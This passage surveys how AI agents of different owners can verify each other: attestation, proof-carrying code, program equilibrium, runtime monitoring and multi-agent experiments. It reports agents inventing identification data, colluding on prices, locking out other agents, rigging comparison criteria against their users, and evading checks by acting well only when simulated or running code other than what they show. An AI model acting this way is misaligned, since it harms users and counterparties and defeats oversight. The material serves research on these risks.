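The signed report should also include the key that protects the conversation. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could use an approved program to produce the report and a different program to communicate.

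The check relies on the chip's maker and on the secrecy of the key. Secrecy is harder to ensure here than in a data centre, because the counterparty's owner can open the machine and may have the most to gain from a false report. *TEE.fail* (2025) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors, and anyone who holds such a key can forge reports.

ARIA also considers secure hardware weaker than programmable cryptography, a family of techniques for computing on private data and proving that a computation was correct. But the hardware is already practical, whereas the cryptography is still too slow for many applications. ARIA suggests using hardware when the stakes are low, and cryptography when they are high and either the computation is small or the parties can wait.

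A hash identifies a program but doesn't describe what it does. The tractor needs another source of evidence that version 4.2 of the baler's software brakes gently. Similarly, an AI agent might prove which language model it uses and that the model's instructions include "never reveal a customer's address". This would show that the model received the instruction, but not that it will obey. Jin cites a 2024 benchmark on which leading models' accuracy in following instructions fell from 87.7% in the first turn of a conversation to 70.7% in the third. Today's models are better, but a model's hash is not evidence of how well it follows instructions. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, those servers also have to supply an attestation.

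### Proofs that travel with the program

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) showed how a computer can run a stranger's program safely without trusting the stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The developer writes a program, proves that it complies, and sends the program and the proof together. The receiving computer works out from the program's code what the proof has to establish, and checks each step of the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still complies.

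The developer does most of the work, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The receiver has to trust only its own checker, the policy, and its model of how the computer executes instructions.

In Necula's scheme, the receiver runs the program itself, whereas a baler runs its own software. A proof that this software never commands hard braking is worthless to the tractor if the baler is running something else. The tractor therefore also needs an attestation that the baler has loaded the program the proof covers. Even then, whether the brakes obey the software's commands depends on how well the baler is maintained.

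The baler's maker may also be unwilling to show its program to every tractor. A zero-knowledge proof, a technique from programmable cryptography, can show that a program has a certain property without revealing the program. For now, it is usually more practical for a laboratory that both makers trust to check the proof and sign a credential for the program's hash, although this brings back a third party.

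No developer can supply such a proof for everything a large language model might do, but a developer could supply one, with an attestation, for a small program that filters the model's actions, like the program that approves shoe purchases in the earlier example.

### What ARIA's programme funds

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to build tools that let AI agents deal securely with each other when neither trusts the other. The tools are meant to turn an owner's vague wishes into a security policy, negotiate a policy that both sides accept, design a protocol to carry it out, and report convincingly on what happened. ARIA offered £200,000 to £2 million per project for tools, and £100,000 to £3 million for research.

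ARIA also plans to fund three research centres, each to build long-term expertise in a different field. The first will study how agents can design and verify their own security protocols. The second will study how physical and biological properties can serve as evidence, for instance that a sensor reading is authentic. The third will work on formal AI security, where ARIA believes basic definitions are missing. Without a definition of robust communication, for example, researchers can observe failures but cannot prove that a system is secure.

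ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven teams that are building tools. One, at the University of Cambridge, embeds watermarks in robots' movements to certify the policy that controls them. This could help a counterparty that can watch a robot but cannot access its hardware. Other work includes isolated environments on secure hardware and the automated design of protocols. Two theory teams have started, and their topics include "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. This resembles proof-carrying code, but the proof covers one answer rather than everything the program might do.

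ARIA will test the tools in an arena where AI agents run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines, while other teams earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA originally planned to launch the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to go live in early 2027, so there are no results yet. Competitors may keep their agents' strategies secret during a season but must publish them to claim a prize. ARIA lists access to another agent's code as one advantage AI agents could have over people, who cannot inspect each other's minds.

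### If each program could read the other

Suppose two trading agents each choose whether to honour a deal or cheat. If both honour it, each gains 3 points. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. An agent gains more by cheating whatever the other does, so two rational agents that choose independently both cheat, although each would gain more if both honoured the deal. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and call the two choices cooperating and defecting.

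In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that receives the text of the other's program before it chooses. One such program is "cooperate if the other text is identical to mine, otherwise defect". If both owners submit it, each gains 3 points. An owner who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gains at most 1. Neither owner can do better by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But the programs defect if their texts differ by even one space, and programs from different makers will practically never be identical.

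*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removed this weakness with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does, and write □X for "there is a proof of X" in a fixed system of arithmetic. By the definition of FairBot, A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. The argument that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

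1. If there is a proof of "A and B", there is a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B.
2. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
3. Together, these give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. The first three steps use only the programs' texts and elementary facts about proofs, so the system can prove the statement in step 3 itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P, the system proves A ∧ B.
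6. A proof of B therefore exists. The first FairBot finds it and cooperates, and the second does the same with the proof of A.

Löb's theorem is surprising because the system seems to prove P from only "if P is provable, then P". The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. The system proves S → (□S → P), by the definition of S.
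2. It can apply this reasoning to proofs, which gives □S → (□□S → □P).
3. If S is provable, the system can also prove that it is, so □S → □□S. With step 2, this gives □S → □P.
4. The theorem assumes □P → P, so □S → P.
5. But "if S is provable, then P" is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
6. Since S is provable, the system proves □S, and with step 4 it proves P.

The result depends on each program acting on a proof. Two programs that instead follow the rule "cooperate exactly if the other does" are guaranteed only to make the same choice (A ↔ B), so both could defect. If each ran the other to find out what it would do, neither would ever finish. Löb's theorem also doesn't justify the unsound circular rule for combining guarantees, because under that rule each machine assumes without proof that the other behaves well.

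FairBot doesn't need the other program to have the same text, and it is hard to exploit. If the proof system proves only true statements, there is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

### Objections to relying on transparency

The theory assumes that the code a system shows is the code it runs. A dishonest system could show FairBot's code and run a program that always defects. In practice, the theory therefore depends on attestation and is subject to all of its weaknesses.

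FairBot may search forever for a proof, but a real program has to stop. Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches of limited length, and showed that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, both defect, even though each would have cooperated if it had found a proof that the other would. For commercial software with millions of lines, nobody knows how to keep the search short enough to be practical.

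For a neural network, there may be no proof short enough to find. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) replaces the proof with a simulation. With a small probability, such as 5%, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after about 20 runs on average and always results in cooperation. A program that always defects gets an average of 1.2 points (5 points in 5% of cases and 1 point in the rest), compared with 3 for cooperating.

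Simulation requires only being able to run the other agent's program, so it could work with a language model, although 20 runs of a long negotiation would take a lot of computation. It also relies on the other agent behaving the same way in a simulation as in reality. An agent that can recognise a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the actual deal.

Transparency also exposes honest agents to exploitation. A seller that can read a buyer's program and its data learns the buyer's spending limit. The seller can also test thousands of offers in private on a copy of the buyer's model and present only the wording that works. Owners therefore have good reasons to keep their agents' code secret, even if they intend to honour every deal.

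### Language models as readers of programs

Language models may make it easier to read another program, because they can judge what it will probably do without proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict and classify the strategies in such programs. They also had models write programs for repeated games in which each side could read the other's code. Some of these programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) used a language model to revise each agent's program in response to the other's, and reached good joint results in several small coordination games and a simulated foraging task.

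A model's opinion of a program gives much weaker assurance than a proof. FairBot's check rules out deception as long as the displayed program is the one that runs, but a deceptive program can be written to look cooperative to a model that reads it. The models in these experiments also read only short programs for simple games rather than reading each other.

Given that restriction, an owner could keep the language model secret and have it write a short program for a single deal, such as "release the payment when the carrier confirms delivery, and return it after ten days if no confirmation arrives". Secure hardware would run the program and attest to it, and the counterparty could read the program or check a proof about it. Neither party would then have to trust the other's model to carry out the payment, but the payment would still depend on whether the carrier's confirmation is true.

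## Monitoring and testing across different owners

If a carrier's confirmation of delivery is false or never comes, somebody has to notice while the deal is still in progress. Runtime monitors can detect this, but what they find depends on the rule they check and how much of the interaction their owner can see.

### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A monitor observes only the beginning of a run, which may continue in many ways. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if it holds in every possible continuation, broken if it holds in none, and open otherwise. Later events cannot change the first two verdicts.

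Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent trade repeatedly in four steps: offer, accept, pay and deliver. The table gives a monitor's verdict on four rules.

| Events so far | No payment before the first acceptance | The seller delivers at least once | A delivery eventually follows every payment | A delivery follows every payment within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| offer | open | open | open | open |
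| offer, pay | broken | open | open | open |
| offer, accept | satisfied | open | open | open |
| offer, accept, pay | satisfied | open | open | open |
| offer, accept, pay, three days without delivery | satisfied | open | open | broken |
| offer, accept, pay, deliver | satisfied | satisfied | open | open |

A monitor can work out these verdicts by rewriting each rule, after every event, into what still has to happen. Once the buyer has accepted, nothing is left of the first rule, so it is satisfied. After a payment, the third rule becomes "a delivery eventually comes, and a delivery eventually follows every later payment". A delivery then removes the first half and leaves the original rule.

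The monitor can never reach a verdict on the third rule, however long it runs. Any finite run could continue with endless payments and no deliveries, which would break the rule, or with deliveries only, which would satisfy it. The monitor can still report that a delivery is outstanding, which may be all the buyer's owner needs. If the protocol ended after one delivery, the monitor could settle the rule, since no further payment could follow. The deadline in the fourth rule lets the monitor detect violations, but it cannot reach a verdict while the parties keep trading and meeting the deadline.

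Other rules can become impossible to decide partway through a run. One example is the rule "either the buyer's first reply is an acceptance, or the seller never stops making offers". If the first reply is anything else, the rule depends only on its second half, which no finite run can confirm or refute, so there is no reason to keep monitoring it. Amjad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a safety property.

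With the rewriting method, the monitor has to detect when what remains of a rule is certain to hold or certain to fail, which can take a lot of computation. A faster monitor that simplifies rules less thoroughly may report "open" when the outcome is already certain.

### What one owner's monitor misses

The table assumes that the monitor sees every event. When the agents have different owners, each owner's monitor sees only its own agent's messages and state. For example, the seller's log may show that the goods left the warehouse, while the buyer's log shows that nothing arrived. Neither monitor can determine whether the carrier lost the goods or the other side is lying.

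A monitor can also miss a violation because its owner reads a message differently from the other party. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order with the delivery date 03-07-2026. If the buyer's system reads this as 7 March and the supplier's as 3 July, the buyer's monitor will report a late delivery months before the supplier's does, even though both have identical copies of the order.

Other violations involve people or agents outside the deal. If a buyer with $100 accepts two offers of $100 from different sellers, each seller's monitor detects no violation until a payment fails to arrive. In an online marketplace, each seller's agent may learn that rivals match its price cuts and follow its price rises. Prices then settle above the competitive level even though the sellers exchange no messages, and only someone who can see the whole market is likely to detect the pattern.

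Owners can detect more by sharing logs. Reid and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each owner signs the entries about its own agents. A signature commits the owner to its account but doesn't prove that the account is true, so a buyer and a seller may sign records that contradict each other. Sharing logs can also reveal customers' details or a buyer's spending limit.

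When logs are combined, the order of their events may be unclear. If two logs contain ten events each and nothing shows which event in one came before which in the other, they can be merged in 184,756 ways. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) relies on a common clock for all the monitors. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) instead describes a monitor that gives the same verdict for every order of independent events. But as the rule being checked gets longer, the size of this monitor can grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

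The alternative is a common monitor that all messages pass through, like the checking program in the negotiation study. It receives the messages in a single order and can block a bad one, but it still can't detect whether the goods arrived. Both owners also have to trust whoever runs it with everything their agents send, every message takes longer, and a fault in the monitor can halt all trade.

### When agents work on shared data

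Agents can also interfere with each other without exchanging messages, like the three programs that shared a number. Language models make this more likely because they take seconds or minutes to act on what they have read. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to prepare a flight booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent then books the 14th. Khan defines five such anomalies:

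| Anomaly | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since it was read |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared while it was planning the call |
| Causal cascade | An agent's result stands, although the system has cancelled an earlier result on which it relied |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended |
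| Split view | Two agents read different values of the same item from different copies of the data |

Khan wrote detectors for the first four and used Verus, a tool for proving properties of programs, to show that each one flags exactly the traces that match its formal definition. The definition for causal cascades is broader than the anomaly itself because an ordinary log doesn't record which results depended on which, so that detector can also flag harmless reads. Khan also verified three programs that control access to shared data and prevent stale generation, though one prevents it only if every agent that reads also writes. Khan proved that suitable designs prevent the other anomalies, including split view.

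The detectors are designed for agents that share one data store and one log of what each agent read and wrote, and when. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but separate owners rarely share such a log. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. This is much like stale generation, but the seller can't detect it because the limit is stored in the buyer's system.

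In 300 sessions with the model GPT-4o, Khan's detector found stale generation in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workflow. Khan designed these workflows to produce different rates, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. In six scenarios based on public templates, stale generation occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions where agents shared a workspace and in none of the other 500. It did not occur in 600 traces from an existing collection of agent runs, but few of those traces involved agents sharing data in this way. Khan could not convert the other 642 traces in the collection.

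A stale value doesn't always change an agent's decision. When Khan repeated flagged steps with the up-to-date value, the decision changed in all 43 cases for an agent that reviewed a document, in 18 of 33 for one that resolved support tickets, and in none of 100 for one that wrote text without relying on what it had read. A monitor that stopped every flagged agent would therefore interrupt a lot of harmless work.

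Logs can also be wrong about the order of events. Khan tested LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, on a task in which a model had to create a database, fill it and then open it to users, all with simulated tools. If the model issued several steps together, LangGraph ran them at the same time, so it could open the database to users before creating it. Steps ran out of order in 24 of 33 such batches, 22 of them with GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem because it issued one step at a time. Running the steps one by one removed the fault. The conversation log showed the intended order in all 33 cases, so an owner who offered it as evidence would not know when it was wrong.

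Preventing conflicts can require little extra processing. One method checks, before an agent's changes take effect, that the values it read are still current. Khan found that this used about 8% more tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, in one workflow, with no clear increase in the other two. Locking data while an agent works on it used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o as running without protection, and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first method uses more tokens when conflicts are frequent, because the agent has to redo its work each time the check fails.

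### What blocking unsafe actions achieves

Some monitors block actions instead of only reporting them. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the earlier example, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. This is a single study of individual agents, not groups, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication.

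Two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters, handled airline bookings and retail orders for simulated customers in 2,970 runs. In some runs, a checker reviewed each action before it took effect and could send it back for revision. The checker was the same model with different instructions. A run counted as safe only if the agent verified the customer's identity, obtained consent for important changes and invented no data.

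| Model and task | Correct, no checker | Safe and correct, no checker | Safe and correct, checker with safety rules | Tokens used with this checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| 20 billion, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| 9 billion, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| 9 billion, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

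The rates were just as low without blocking, so blocking did not cause them. The agents were rarely safe to begin with, and the checker at least doubled the computation for little or no improvement. The larger model invented data in about 94% of its retail runs. In one, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the simulated shop accepted this as identification. When the checker rejected an action, the agent usually failed to find a safe alternative.

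The 94% figure for blocked actions is less reliable. It is the highest rate in any setting, and Sah and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of unsafe actions and in another as a share of runs. It also fits poorly with their other results, because 20.9% of tasks in the same setting still ended correctly but unsafely. More capable models might recover better from a rejection, but Sah and colleagues did not test this.

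Blocking an action creates a further problem when the other system has a different owner. If the buyer's monitor blocks a payment after the buyer has accepted, the seller may already have set the goods aside. The buyer's system then also has to cancel the order, and engineers need to verify that it does.

### Who can test, monitor and intervene

A monitor is useful only if somebody can act on its reports. Who can test, monitor and intervene depends on which of the three tiers in the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues applies:

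| Tier | Who can test the agents together | Who can monitor | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation | The organisation, which can log everything | The organisation, which can stop any agent |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | The organisations jointly, if the rules provide for it | Each organisation for its own agents, and a shared system or platform for the whole group | Each organisation for its own agents, and a platform that can delay deals or suspend agents |
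| Open environment | Nobody, though each owner can test its own agent against simulated attackers | Each owner for its own agent, with voluntary sharing of incidents | Each owner for its own agent only |

Even a single organisation may struggle to use its powers, because agents act faster than people can review their decisions. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also recommend testing the agents together while introducing deliberate faults, such as late replies and corrupted messages.

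When several organisations own the agents, nobody can inspect all of them. An owner can test its own agents against stand-ins for the others, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the others work. An owner also cannot undo a deal with another organisation on its own, so Reid and colleagues propose cooling-off periods during which people can still cancel.

In an open environment, the report advises owners to treat every counterparty as a possible attacker and to limit what their own agents can do and spend. An owner can encounter outside agents without choosing to. If a company builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company's tests no longer cover the whole interaction. The report lists possible controls for each tier but doesn't measure how well they work.

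### How drone operators do it

Drone deliveries are a working example of the middle tier. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised the companies Wing and Zipline to fly in the same airspace near Dallas, beyond the sight of their pilots. The companies' systems keep the drones apart by sharing flight plans, without traditional air traffic control. The industry standard for such systems, ASTM F3548, works roughly as follows:

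1. An operator's system describes a planned flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times.
2. It asks a shared directory which other operators have plans nearby, and obtains the details from their systems.
3. If its plan conflicts with one of higher priority, it has to change the plan. The same applies to a conflict with an existing plan of equal priority, unless the regulator allows the overlap.
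4. To register the plan, it gives the directory the current version code of every nearby plan. If one of the codes is out of date, the directory refuses, and the system has to fetch the new details and check again.

The last step prevents stale generation between different owners without a complete shared log, because the directory holds only an index of the plans and each operator keeps the details of its own plans.

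InterUSS, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation, provides automated tests of whether these systems work together. A test program requests conflicting flights from several operators' systems. It checks that the right system gives way, that a rejected plan does not appear in the directory, and that each system gives the others correct details of its flights. Such tests are possible because everyone has agreed on the messages, the priorities and a way for the test program to request flights. They show how the systems handle these conflicts, but not whether a drone will keep to its plan in a strong wind.

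### Who answers for a joint failure

The FAA's 2020 concept for drone traffic makes operators and the companies that provide their traffic services responsible for coordinating and managing flights under FAA rules. The regulator therefore knows whom to approach after an accident, but it still has to find out which system caused the accident.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigation into a failure involving several agents may not find a culprit. The records may be incomplete, or they may be too complicated for anyone to identify the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs help with the first two problems. In the third case, an investigator can attribute the failure only to the agents as a group, so Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable.

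The buyer and seller could agree, for example, that the seller bears any loss until the buyer's system confirms that the goods have arrived. If a parcel disappears, they know who pays even if nobody finds out what happened to it. The buyer might falsely deny receiving the goods, so the seller would also want evidence from the carrier.

Such agreements require each side to know who owns the other agent, which is often impossible in open environments. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. An agent that breaks a deal can return under a new identity, and a victim with a log that proves the breach may still not know whom to sue.

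## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

An owner who cannot inspect or sue a counterparty can still test its own agent before using it, but most tests involve one agent at a time. Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that the reports AI companies publish with new models contain almost no tests of several agents together. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this gap is serious, because agents often did worse together than their individual results would predict. But the causes differ, and better tests of single agents would have revealed some of them.

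### One agent for everyone, or one each

Suppose eight researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. One agent could plan for all eight, or each researcher could have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The paper calls the agent that serves everyone the coordinator. In the teams below, each agent served one user and could message the others.

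| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Code changes competing for a place in a release | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the maximum | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

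In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator sees everyone's requests, so its results show what was achievable, not what an owner would learn from testing one agent. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues also ran an agent with a single user and no competitors, which is closer to an ordinary test. Teams of eight and sixteen fell short of that result too.

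No single remedy worked everywhere. For the computing budget, adding an agent with no jobs of its own to lead the team helped. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator if the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value. For the code changes, telling the agents the order of priority and which change to drop raised both models to 97%. In the clinic, agents often offered patients advice or a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, above what the coordinators achieved without those instructions.

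A lead made almost no difference to group orders, where agents tended to place the order before reading the message with the special request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs unchanged, 45.5% succeeded. The success rate was 73.1% when the ordering system rejected any order placed before the agent had read its messages. In the clinic, however, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them.

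### Unclear responsibility

As teams with a computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Psychologists call a similar effect in people "diffusion of responsibility", in which each bystander leaves the helping to others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in teams that shared a goal. Either one agent or a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The test data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. Each model did about 30 runs in each arrangement.

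With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a model's capability nor its result on the other task predicted how much worse its teams would do.

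On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents shrank from 24 points to 4. Because they assigned the arrangements at random, they could show that working in a team caused the harm. They only observed the three behaviours, so it is less certain that the behaviours explain the harm. On the recommender task, the same adjustment removed only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance.

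The most direct remedy was to have the manager name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. With a safety lead, the share of sepsis cases caught rose 26 points on average, enough to close the gap, but there was no clear effect on the recommender. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was more reliable, and improved the recommender by 8.5 points, closing about two-thirds of its gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety.

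When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on these experiments, argues that the chief executive had a role but no real control, such as the power to cancel work. But the team leads in *Worse Together* helped even when they could only give advice, so clear instructions about what to look after may matter as much as power.

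### The same choice at the same time

Copies of a model with similar instructions tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, isolated this effect. Nine agents each had one job to submit to one of two servers, A or B, without seeing what the others chose. A had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs, while B could process two. If a agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

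min(a, 6) + min(b, 2)

Nine agents would complete eight jobs if seven used server A and two used the smaller server, B, but only six if all nine used A. After seeing a record that A was working again, agents running four of the five models sent all or nearly all their jobs there and completed about six. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed an average of 4.9. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the average would have been 7.4.

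Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number, without saying what it was for. Different numbers can lead otherwise identical agents to choose differently, as different coin tosses do for the corridor robots. When the nine agents had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 7.25 jobs, compared with 6.00 without numbers and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. Gemini also improved to 7.25, but Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A, whatever its number.

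Testing one agent repeatedly and counting its choices would have revealed this problem. Checking only whether it picks a working server would not have, because A is a sensible choice for any one agent. Ezaki and colleagues predicted the groups' average results from how often agents with the same input made each choice. Where the choices varied at all, the predictions were off by an average of 0.06 jobs.

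Overlapping errors, which make a checking agent less useful, also reduce the value of a larger group. If the errors of n agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten worth about 2.2. Adding agents hardly helps, since the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5 and 2.5 in these cases. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) likewise finds that correlated errors do not average out in larger groups in financial markets, where each agent's trades also change what the others respond to. Mixing models is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in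 Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors also correlate across models, especially larger ones and those from the same company.

Similar agents may also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic describes both as collusion, but the second case is less clear because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price stayed above cost, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

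### Misplaced trust

In an experiment on lying, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions per run, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Because the scouts were simple scripts, the experiment revealed this weakness by testing only one agent.

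In a second experiment, four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents should have settled the matter in favour of the right one. In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so an owner who had tested only single agents would have expected the groups to do very well.

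Agents trust a source too much when they believe the lying scout, and too little when they ignore a colleague's decisive fact. Making them more sceptical in general would therefore reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

### Conflicting instructions

In one experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages. The experiment ran 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

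More capable models did not always behave better. According to a reader's *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, Sonnet 5 ranked second in truces, behind Mythos 5 and ahead of the more powerful Mythos Preview. Some truces with Mythos models came only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout.

Agents that call a truce can still fail their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in the Rust programming language looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' tasks. No outcome could have satisfied all three users, but engineers could require an agent to ask its user before it damages another agent's work or gives up its own task.

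*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) notes that the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents full administrative rights. The results therefore show how such a conflict develops but don't measure how often one would occur in practice.

### What a test of one agent could reveal

These four causes call for different tests. An agent working alone could pass an ordinary test in every case, but a tester can often imitate the part of the group that causes the trouble:

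| Cause | Test of one agent that could reveal it | What still needs a group |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents make the same choice | Repeat one situation many times and calculate the result if everyone chooses this way | How the agents react to the congestion they cause |
| Misplaced trust | Add scripted partners, some that lie and some that overlook a decisive fact | Whether the agents share what they know, and how errors spread |
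| Conflicting instructions | Have a script repeatedly undo the agent's work | How far both sides escalate, and what truce they reach |
| Unclear responsibility | Assign the agent one part of a job and put a serious fault in another part | Whether anybody in the team deals with the fault |

The evidence for these tests is uneven. Ezaki and colleagues showed that the first test can predict a group's average result, and the scouts are an example of the second. The other two follow from the proposed causes, but none of these studies tried either one. Testers would also have to know in advance which kind of trouble to imitate.

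### How much the evidence supports

All these experiments used simulated settings, and most groups consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, as did Anthropic. In *Worse Together*, a program scored the outcomes, but language models judged whether agents had consented to interference or invented facts, and nobody compared those judgements with human ones.

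Groups can also be useful. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely. In the parts of the software that both searched, the two approaches found about the same number of flaws per token. Finding flaws suits a group because one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work.

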